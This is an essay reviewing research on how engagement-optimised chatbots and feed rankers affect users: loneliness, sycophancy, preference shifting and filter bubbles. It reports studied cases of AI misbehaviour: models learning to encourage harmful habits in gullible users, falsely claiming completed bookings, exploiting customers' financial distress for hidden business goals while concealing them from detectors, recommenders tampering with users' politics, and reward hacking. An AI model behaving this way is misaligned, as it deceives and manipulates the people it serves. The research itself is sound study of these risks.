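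In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

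After adjusting for starting scores, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier (coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and showed more problematic use (0.04) and emotional dependence (0.10). The link with dependence was the strongest.

But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot, not the amount of use. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week may have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more. The average participant used it for only 5.3 minutes a day, so we can learn little from the trial about people who spend hours with a companion. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample. Because every group used AI, Fang and colleagues could not rule out the holidays or the season as the cause.

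The comparison between versions does not clearly show that warmth increases dependence. At equal levels of use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than people who used text. But they also used it longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text users, so comparing people at equal levels of use leaves out any harm the engaging voice did by keeping them talking. Text replies validated people's feelings more often than either voice did, which fits the idea that approval encourages dependence, but text and voice differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

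Some studies have found that AI companions make people less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposes that this is mainly because they make people feel heard, and that feeling heard matters more than the chatbot's performance. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind as evidence of a real benefit, before documenting companions' manipulative replies to users who say goodbye. In one such earlier study, participants talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

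These findings are compatible with the trial's. A conversation with a chatbot may relieve loneliness that evening, even though a month of such conversations may reduce the time someone spends with friends. It is equally possible that the people who use chatbots most would have been lonely that month anyway.

Interviews suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional support. Many had turned to them because therapy was too expensive, they had moved away from friends, or they did not want to burden people. They described real help as well as dependence and one-sided validation, and often kept using the chatbot despite their worries. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." For someone like this, less time with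 the chatbot would not necessarily mean more time with people. A sample of 18 volunteers can't show how common this is.

### Approval and outrage

Flattery draws high ratings in roughly the way outrage drew comments. In both cases, people respond to something that does not serve them well, the system counts the response as success, and optimisation produces more of it. The GPT-4o update is a plausible example of the whole sequence.

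The parallel is weaker for other signals. If a company counts messages, its assistant may learn to provoke users instead, and the angry replies to manipulative goodbyes look a lot like the angry comments on Facebook. If the company measures retention, the effect of approval is still unknown.

Approval may also be harder to correct. A survey of Twitter users was enough to reveal the problem with the political tweets the ranker chose, but people asked about a flattering chatbot tend to say they want more. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but in the three-week study people continued to find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one. They also chose it when they had alternatives, which is a reason to doubt another of OpenAI's remedies, letting users choose a personality.

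Flattery is also harder to detect because the conversations are private. If an assistant wrongly supports someone in a quarrel, the other person never sees the reply and can't rate it, while the user may be satisfied with it. To find such cases, a company can't rely on users to report them and has to test whether the assistant would give the same verdict if someone else asked.

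## Systems that gain by changing the user

Flattery works because people already like approval, but a company that rewards its assistant for what users do over weeks or months may end up rewarding it for changing what they like. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her old diet. She ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

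Alice has undergone a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by the system serving them. Many such shifts are welcome. People use a language tutor or a music service partly because they hope to start enjoying things they don't enjoy yet. The worrying shifts are those that happen because they raise the system's score, whether or not they benefit the person.

### Intended, accidental and selected influence

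Sometimes a company intends its system to influence the user. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants with a business goal in their hidden instructions. In one scenario, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

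Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. The experiment measured only what the models wrote about single decisions. It didn't test whether anyone would have given in, or whether the models could cause lasting changes in what people want.

A recommender can also change users' beliefs as a side effect, even if doing so doesn't improve its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that people who have seen a false news story tend to find it more believable afterwards.

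In the remaining case, nobody plans the influence, but training selects for it because it is rewarded. This case is the hardest to guard against, because there is no instruction to find and better optimisation makes the influence stronger. An outsider who sees only the chat may be unable to tell whether the influence came from training or from a sales instruction. When the models in the customer-service experiment were also told to hide their goal, a detector trained on openly pushy replies scored 53 at spotting pushes that came from the company, where 50 is chance. Training the detector on more varied examples raised its score to 84.

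### What a second visit is worth

Suppose an assistant can answer a common question in two ways. Answer X earns 1 point per visit and brings the user back with probability 0.3. Answer Y earns 0.9 points and brings the user back with probability 0.6. If returning users always get the same kind of answer, the total value V of a user is today's reward r plus the chance p of starting again from the same position:

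V = r + pV, so V = r/(1 − p)

| | Reward now | Chance of return | Reward over two visits | Reward in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 1 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| Answer Y | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 2.25 |

A system that optimises one turn at a time picks X, while one that optimises for the long run picks Y. Looking ahead just one visit is enough to change the choice.

The calculation does not depend on why people come back. Answer Y may be better advice that takes a day to appreciate, it may leave out a step so that the user has to ask again, or it may get people used to asking the assistant before they think for themselves. Any of these would give the same 0.6, but only the last changes what the user wants.

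A longer horizon can also protect users. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait scores highest on the current visit but erodes trust, so a recommender optimized only for the current visit shows it, while one optimized over a longer horizon doesn't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, planning further ahead leads the system to harm the user. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. If showing him nothing scores 0, the system loses by influencing Bob over one round, breaks even over two and comes out ahead over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the user has two possible sets of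 preferences and cannot return to the original set after changing. If the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever could, then over a long enough horizon the best strategy always includes changing the user.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

If long horizons create the incentive, a developer might try to remove it by training only on immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably this works. They call an incentive hidden when changing the users would raise the system's score but training does not teach the system to change them.

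The simplest test is a game that a program plays against its past self. In each round, the program can give up half a point to add a full point to its reward in the next round. This trade represents investing in a change to the user. A program trained only on the current round should not make the trade, and with ordinary training, the programs almost never did.

The researchers then added an outer loop of selection. They trained many copies of the program side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. The programs now often accepted a lower score in the current round for a higher one in the next. Each copy's own training still covered only the current round, but copies that happened to make this trade scored well a round later and were duplicated. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this behavior more common.

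In a toy news recommender, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift faster and further. It also sped up the change in who used the service, as some types of user left. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, so weak systems may look safer than strong ones. The simulation built in drift by assuming that seeing an article on a topic always raised a user's interest in it. The experiment therefore shows what selection does if people's interests are malleable, but it doesn't measure how malleable they are in reality.

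Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment as a remedy, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that are trained to take later outcomes into account. They say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where its choices had no effect on people's later preferences. This definition excludes accidental influence, meaning influence that did not shape the recommender's strategy.

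In one simulation, five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, each received 30 political articles. Articles from the opposing side pushed users further toward their own, an assumption based on research about polarisation. The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user clicked on. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more left-wing. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, because no article it could show would change that user's views.

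A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards. A company could therefore give up tampering without losing much reward, but training repeatedly led to tampering even though the gain was small.

### Which version of the user should count?

Detecting a harmful shift requires some idea of how people would have changed anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose comparing a user's preferences under the recommender with their "natural" development, which they approximate by simulating what would happen if recommendations were random. The measure adds up, over all the items a person chose,

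value to the user as the system has changed them − value to the user as they would naturally have become

Suppose that after a month of recommendations someone values political videos at 0.8, but would have valued them at 0.3 without the recommender. Each political video then adds 0.5 to the measure. The company can use large totals to decide where to look for harm, but they don't prove it, because the person may have discovered a real interest.

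In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed people's preferences toward a single point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser extent. By a version of this measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences.

Knowing how a user has changed does not settle whether a system should follow their earlier or later wishes. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each. Following the user's original wishes can lock people into views they would otherwise outgrow. Judging by their final wishes places no limit on how the system changes them, since a user it has won over will approve of the change. The strictest rule accepts a system only if every version of the person, changed or unchanged, would prefer it to no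 system at all. In Bob's case, the only strategy that meets this rule is to do nothing.

This is a serious obstacle to a general solution, but a smaller one to practical improvement. Teachers and friends also change people without a theory of which self has authority, mostly in acceptable ways. Carroll and colleagues hope that assistants can reach similar compromises.

### What real feeds have shown

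All these demonstrations use invented users. Studies of real people have found that what they see can affect their mood, beliefs and preferences, and YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning. A feed could therefore learn to change people because doing so increases its reward, but this evidence doesn't show that any feed has. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

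The audits of Twitter and X cannot show whether a ranker changes what people want, because they compared what the ranker showed with what people wanted at one point in time. A platform could test this much better by randomly assigning people to rankers with short or long horizons and asking them over several months what they want to see. Until someone publishes such an experiment, there is good theoretical reason to expect an incentive to change users, but little evidence of how large it is.

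### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model to produce more of what the simulated users had liked and less of what those users had disliked. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four situations.

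- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drug use. The model learned to give it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users who asked for advice were undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation.
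- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from the Gemma-2 family with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not all real users would reward a therapy chatbot for praising drug use, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in the "gameable" group rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while treating everyone else properly. It also did this when other differences, rather than hints of gullibility, distinguished the groups.

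So small a group is enough because the model can treat it differently from everyone else. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and harmful encouragement earns 1 point of reward with them and loses 1 point with anyone else. Encouraging everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training removes the behavior. Encouraging only the gameable users raises the average by 0.02, and nothing in the training discourages it. A company that monitored average satisfaction would see a tiny improvement.

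Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but otherwise did little, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making one, which is harder to catch. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect a problem with the harmful models, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model.

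The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to pick out users who reward harm, if there are any. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users behave this way and chose situations where they expected trouble. They call the advice setting unrealistic. They did not test real users because that would have been expensive and ethically difficult. As partial support, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince real evaluators of wrong answers.

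The model also mostly learned to exploit wishes users already had, rather than to change them. The therapy users, for example, already wanted encouragement. The advice conversations were the only ones where the model got more reward by first changing what the user did, and two turns were enough for that. When the researchers tried optimising over up to ten steps, training became unstable and the extra steps added no significant harm. They saw this as a weakness of their method that better techniques might fix.

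### Training on real conversations

Some of those techniques now exist. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training on real users' conversations, including their long-term history, and reports better personalised answers. The training used a fixed set of past conversations, but the paper recommends that deployed models learn continuously from their own users.

Slingshot has come closer to such a loop with Ash, its mental-health chatbot. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model on real conversations to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as voice an insight, complain, or return within a certain number of days. They combined the predictions into one weighted score, as a feed's value model does, and trained the chatbot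 to prefer replies with high scores. In a live A/B test, the new version significantly raised retention.

Before that, they tested different weights on simulated users. Rewarding only the predicted chance of return raised predicted retention less than half as much as the full mix did. One reply has very little effect on whether someone comes back days later, so the signal is too faint to train on. This is somewhat reassuring about the two-answer example, where the return rates are known and far apart.

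But simply rewarding replies that got users to agree with the chatbot achieved 95% of the gain. Such weights also led users to write shorter messages with fewer signs of distress. The researchers attributed this to people disclosing less rather than feeling better. Slingshot chose a mix of 26 signals to avoid such effects. The simulation suggests that agreement can raise retention after all, though simulated users are weak evidence for how lonely or troubled people behave over months.

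This is training for long-term behaviour on data from real users, but it isn't a replication of the targeting result. Zhu and colleagues measured whether people returned and how they talked. They did not test whether Ash had changed what people wanted or treated susceptible users differently.

Training over whole conversations does not eliminate reward hacking either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a counselling model was trained in multi-turn conversations with simulated clients. Its reward kept rising, but its score on a separate counselling test improved and then fell. Among other tricks, it learned to ask several questions in one message, as it also did when trained on single replies.

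### How a short-sighted system gets a long view

Meta's reinforcement learning for its AI characters scores one reply at a time, so it would favour X in the two-answer example. Scoring this way rules out strategies that give up reward now to get more later, like the one in the polarisation simulation. It can still reward influence that raises the current reply's score, such as flattery or a false claim to have booked a flight.

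The protection also depends on what the score measures. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, shows how one-reply training can optimise for long-run reward. The company logs complete conversations and records, for each reply, the total reward that followed it. It trains a reward model to predict that total, then uses the predictions as scores in its usual one-reply training. In the example, the scores for X and Y change from 1 and 0.9 to 1.43 and 2.25, so the same training method now favours Y. The researchers prove that a model whose replies improve by this score also does better over the whole conversation. They tested the method only on simulated negotiations, but describe how to run it as a series of A/B tests that track outcomes such as purchases.

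Repeated A/B tests can have a similar effect even if the reward model scores each reply on its own. Suppose the current assistant gives answer Y half the time, and a new version happens to give it 60% of the time. The new version scores slightly lower per visit, 0.94 instead of 0.95, but 48% of its users return, compared with 45%. By the usual rule of thumb, about 4,400 users per group are enough to detect that difference in retention. If the company judges by retention, it ships the new version. Five such steps would take Y from half of the answers to all of them. The company's choice between versions has the same role as the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

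This kind of selection is much weaker than training. Each test yields one decision, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model after every batch of replies. In this example, those adjustments also keep pulling the model back toward X. Selection can only favour behaviour that already differs among the candidates. Meta and Slingshot each reported only eight rounds, few by evolutionary standards. A company that tested hundreds of variants a month would more closely resemble the large populations in which the hidden incentive appeared most strongly.

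The length of a test also limits which changes in users it can select for. Each new test assigns users at random, so earlier versions have shaped both groups equally, and a version gains only from changes in its users that improve its results before the test ends. A seven-day test can favor a version for forming a habit within a week, but not for slowly changing someone's politics or friendships. A company needs longer tests to notice slow harms, but if it also judges those tests by retention, they can select for slow influence that raises retention.

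## Filter bubbles and personalised agreement

In the early 2010s the activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the way personalisation narrows what a person sees. He worried that search engines and feeds would learn what people agreed with and hide the rest. In public debate the term soon also came to include the claims that this narrowing changes what people believe and makes them dislike their political opponents more. Researchers call this dislike affective polarisation and often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel toward the other party, from 0 to 100.

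Whether people see mostly agreeable posts, whether their opinions change, and whether they grow more hostile to the other party are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Someone can see mostly agreeable posts for years and keep the same opinions, or come to loathe the other party without changing their mind about taxes.

### What feeds show people

In the summer of 2020, the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) calculated these shares from data on all active American adult users. Only about one in five users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Politics and news each made up roughly 7% of what the median user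 saw, so most of the like-minded content was not openly political.

People choose their own friends, so these figures don't isolate the ranker's effect. To measure that effect, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) lists the Facebook results, and the last row is calculated from them by subtraction.

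| Source of content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% |

The ranker showed people more from their own side, slightly more from the other side, and less from sources in the middle. The pattern for political news looks more like a bubble. In another study that Iyer summarises, liberal and conservative audiences differed more in the news they saw than in the news they could have seen, and even more in what they clicked on or shared. Pages and groups separated them more than friends did.

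On X, by contrast, ranking gave Democrats a more conservative mix of political posts, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that American users would see with and without ranking in 2023. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. It also cut posts from news organisations from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, and showed more posts from political activists, especially those on the user's own side.

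Twitter's feed ranking already tilted to the right before Elon Musk bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million accounts without personalised ranking, and found that the ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

Language models may narrow feeds further as platforms start using them for ranking. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had three models reorder real YouTube recommendations, using the viewing histories of 97 Americans. When the instructions mentioned only personalisation, the models picked more relevant videos from a narrower ideological range. Two of them also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such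 videos before. Adding a few lines about diversity and harmful content to the instructions greatly reduced both effects, and the results were still more relevant than YouTube's own order.

### The emergency measures of 2020

Guess and colleagues also found that Facebook's ranker showed people 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did. Facebook was not running its usual algorithm for the whole experiment, however, so this result may not show that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their published study.

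Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period. If the emergency measures caused the whole drop, Facebook's ordinary ranker would have shown 0.591 / 0.76, or 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, a reduction of 22% instead of 41%. This calculation is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and their dates don't quite match.

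The criticism is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the results on opinions. The researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked feed, so they could have missed harm that the ordinary ranker does. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated Meta's collaboration with the researchers, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

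### What feeds do to opinions

The chronological feed made people spend much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but it had no significant effect on their political views, their knowledge of the election or whether they voted.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the bubble theory more directly. For three months, they reduced like-minded content from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed for a random half of 23,377 Facebook users. On a typical day, views of such content fell from 143 to 92. They found no effect on any of eight measures, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. They could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users partly resisted the change by engaging more often with the like-minded posts they still saw.

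Other experiments from the same project had similar results. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% and detected no effect, even on people who had seen a lot of it. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads from the feed for six weeks did not detectably change knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

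On YouTube, critics worried more about recommendations that lead viewers to extremes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of the site that the researchers built. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, one group got two recommendations from each side. The other got three that agreed with the video they had just seen and one that did not.

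The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, the liberal share of chosen videos fell by 12 percentage points. But opinions barely moved. The only significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, on a 0-to-1 scale, and both came from the same experiment. In the fourth study, the researchers assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and again saw little change.

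The average session lasted 23 minutes, so these experiments can't rule out an effect of watching for years. They also can't rule out an effect on a small group of susceptible people. The videos themselves could persuade, since moderates' opinions depended on whether their first video was liberal or conservative, but changing the mix of later recommendations added little.

Gauthier and colleagues did find a political effect, after seven weeks on X with 4,965 users. Unlike the Facebook researchers, they tested what happens when people switch a ranker on as well as off. Among users who had started with the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranker became:

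- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

A combined index of political attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Among users who had started with the ranker, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

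This is probably because the ranker changes whom people follow. Users who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, while users who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still reflected years of earlier recommendations.

One reason for caution is that only about 1,200 participants had started with the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Another is that the effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats saw more conservative posts too, but their opinions hardly changed.

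### What makes people dislike the other party

None of these experiments found a clear effect on affective polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* by targeting hostile posts instead of posts from one side. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 US election. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

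In one experiment, the extension moved these posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them. After a week, participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American public opinion. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the 95% interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

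In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling about five points less angry on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt about five points angrier. The changes in emotion were no longer significant after the experiment ended. Removing the posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, so a platform might be able to remove them without losing much engagement.

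The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people colder toward the other party, but it did not compare X's ranker with a feed without one. The audit by Milli and colleagues partly addresses this gap, since it found that Twitter's ranker favoured tweets hostile to the other side.

### Why null and positive results can both stand

The findings look contradictory only if "the algorithm" is one thing with one effect.

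| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on opinions | Effect on dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram rankers off | 3 months | None detected | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations | About 23 minutes | Very small at most | No clear effect |
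| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranker off | 7 weeks | None detected | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranker on | 7 weeks | More conservative | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | Not tested | About 2 degrees either way |

Nyhan and colleagues could have detected an effect on Facebook as large as the 0.12 SD that Gauthier and colleagues found on X, so low precision does not explain the difference. But they took something away from people who had used Facebook for years, while the effect on X came from giving people something new. People who have already learned an opinion from a feed may keep it when the feed changes.

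The treatments also differed. When Facebook cut like-minded content by a third, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of a category of hostile posts that had filled a tenth of their participants' feeds. Both results make sense if hostile posts breed dislike and merely like-minded ones do not. This can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content almost by half and still had no detectable effect on how people felt about the other party.

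X's ranker pushed most users in the same political direction, but a reduction in like-minded content on Facebook pushed liberals and conservatives in opposite directions. None of the experiments could test what happens when everybody's feed changes at once and politicians adapt, as the Polish party said it did after Facebook's 2018 change.

### What an assistant changes

Even a very one-sided feed includes other people, who may reply with objections or post articles the user disagrees with. An assistant gives one answer, which nobody else is there to dispute, and it can tailor the argument to the person who asked.

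Conversation may also change what people look for. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 people researched a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. They used either a conventional search engine or a chatbot, with or without links to its sources. Every system searched the same 47 documents, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. Chatbot users asked more questions that favoured their existing view than search engine users did. The documents were balanced, so the narrowing began with the users. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made their questions even more one-sided.

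A chatbot with a memory can also learn the user's opinions. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, and each student asked 90 questions on average. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and compared their answers with those the same models gave without any history.

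On requests for personal advice, three of the five models agreed more with users when they had a short user profile, like the ones that memory features store. Agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout agreed 25% more when it had the full conversations, but didn't change significantly with a profile. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

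Artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user still made Llama 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9% more agreeable, so some of this effect was not due to personalisation. Long conversations may make some models more compliant regardless of their content.

The political results fit the idea of a bubble better. Two models explained political topics with and without each student's history, and students rated how well each explanation reflected their views. Adding the history moved explanations toward the student's views only when the model could infer them, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Students said GPT 4.1 Mini understood their politics at least fairly well in 71% of cases and Claude in 45%.

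A platform assistant may have evidence of a user's political views even if the user has never mentioned politics to it. Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app already uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram to tailor its responses. That activity might include following a senator on Instagram for years.

In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who rely on a model for long enough may end up in an "echo chamber" they can't escape. This goes further than his data, because the study measured how the models' answers changed and did not test whether anyone's beliefs changed as a result. It also covered only 38 students and used models that are no longer the latest.

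### True examples and a false belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026) measured beliefs in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They argue that an assistant can mislead a perfectly rational person without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what the person already thinks.

Their experiment uses an old puzzle in which people guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Suppose someone can't decide between "any three even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two", using only numbers from 2 to 20. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences of three even numbers, but only 8 of them go up by two. The person suggests the narrower rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If examples are drawn at random from the sequences that fit the rule, this one has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. The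 odds on the narrow rule therefore rise 125-fold, and the person is now more than 99% sure of it.

That reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked at random from all the sequences that obey the true rule, "any three even numbers". But it picked 8-10-12 because that sequence fitted the guess. A random choice would have contradicted the guess more than 99% of the time, and one contradiction is enough to rule it out.

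Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many rational users, this sort of help does not change the chance of settling on each rule from what it was after the first clue, but each user becomes more confident in their own guess.

An experiment tested the idea with 557 people and a chatbot running GPT-5.1. Participants tried to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, which was that all three had to be even. They saw three sequences, starting with 2-4-6, and after each one they stated their guess at the rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

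| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they knew they hadn't worked it out.

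In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking but didn't tell it which sequences to choose. Of the people in this group, 11.8% found the rule, so enthusiasm alone did not make people do worse than with the default chatbot. The choice of examples seems to matter more than the compliments. Training an assistant to sound less flattering could therefore leave this problem in place, and fact-checking would not catch it because the examples contain no errors.

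The experiment has limits. Nobody's identity depends on a number puzzle, and people may hold political beliefs too firmly for a few examples to affect them. Among people given random examples, 16.1% dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This may have affected the comparison somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold difference.

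### When chatbots correct people

An AI assistant can also weaken false beliefs by answering a person's particular reasons for holding them, which a leaflet or a television programme can't do. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

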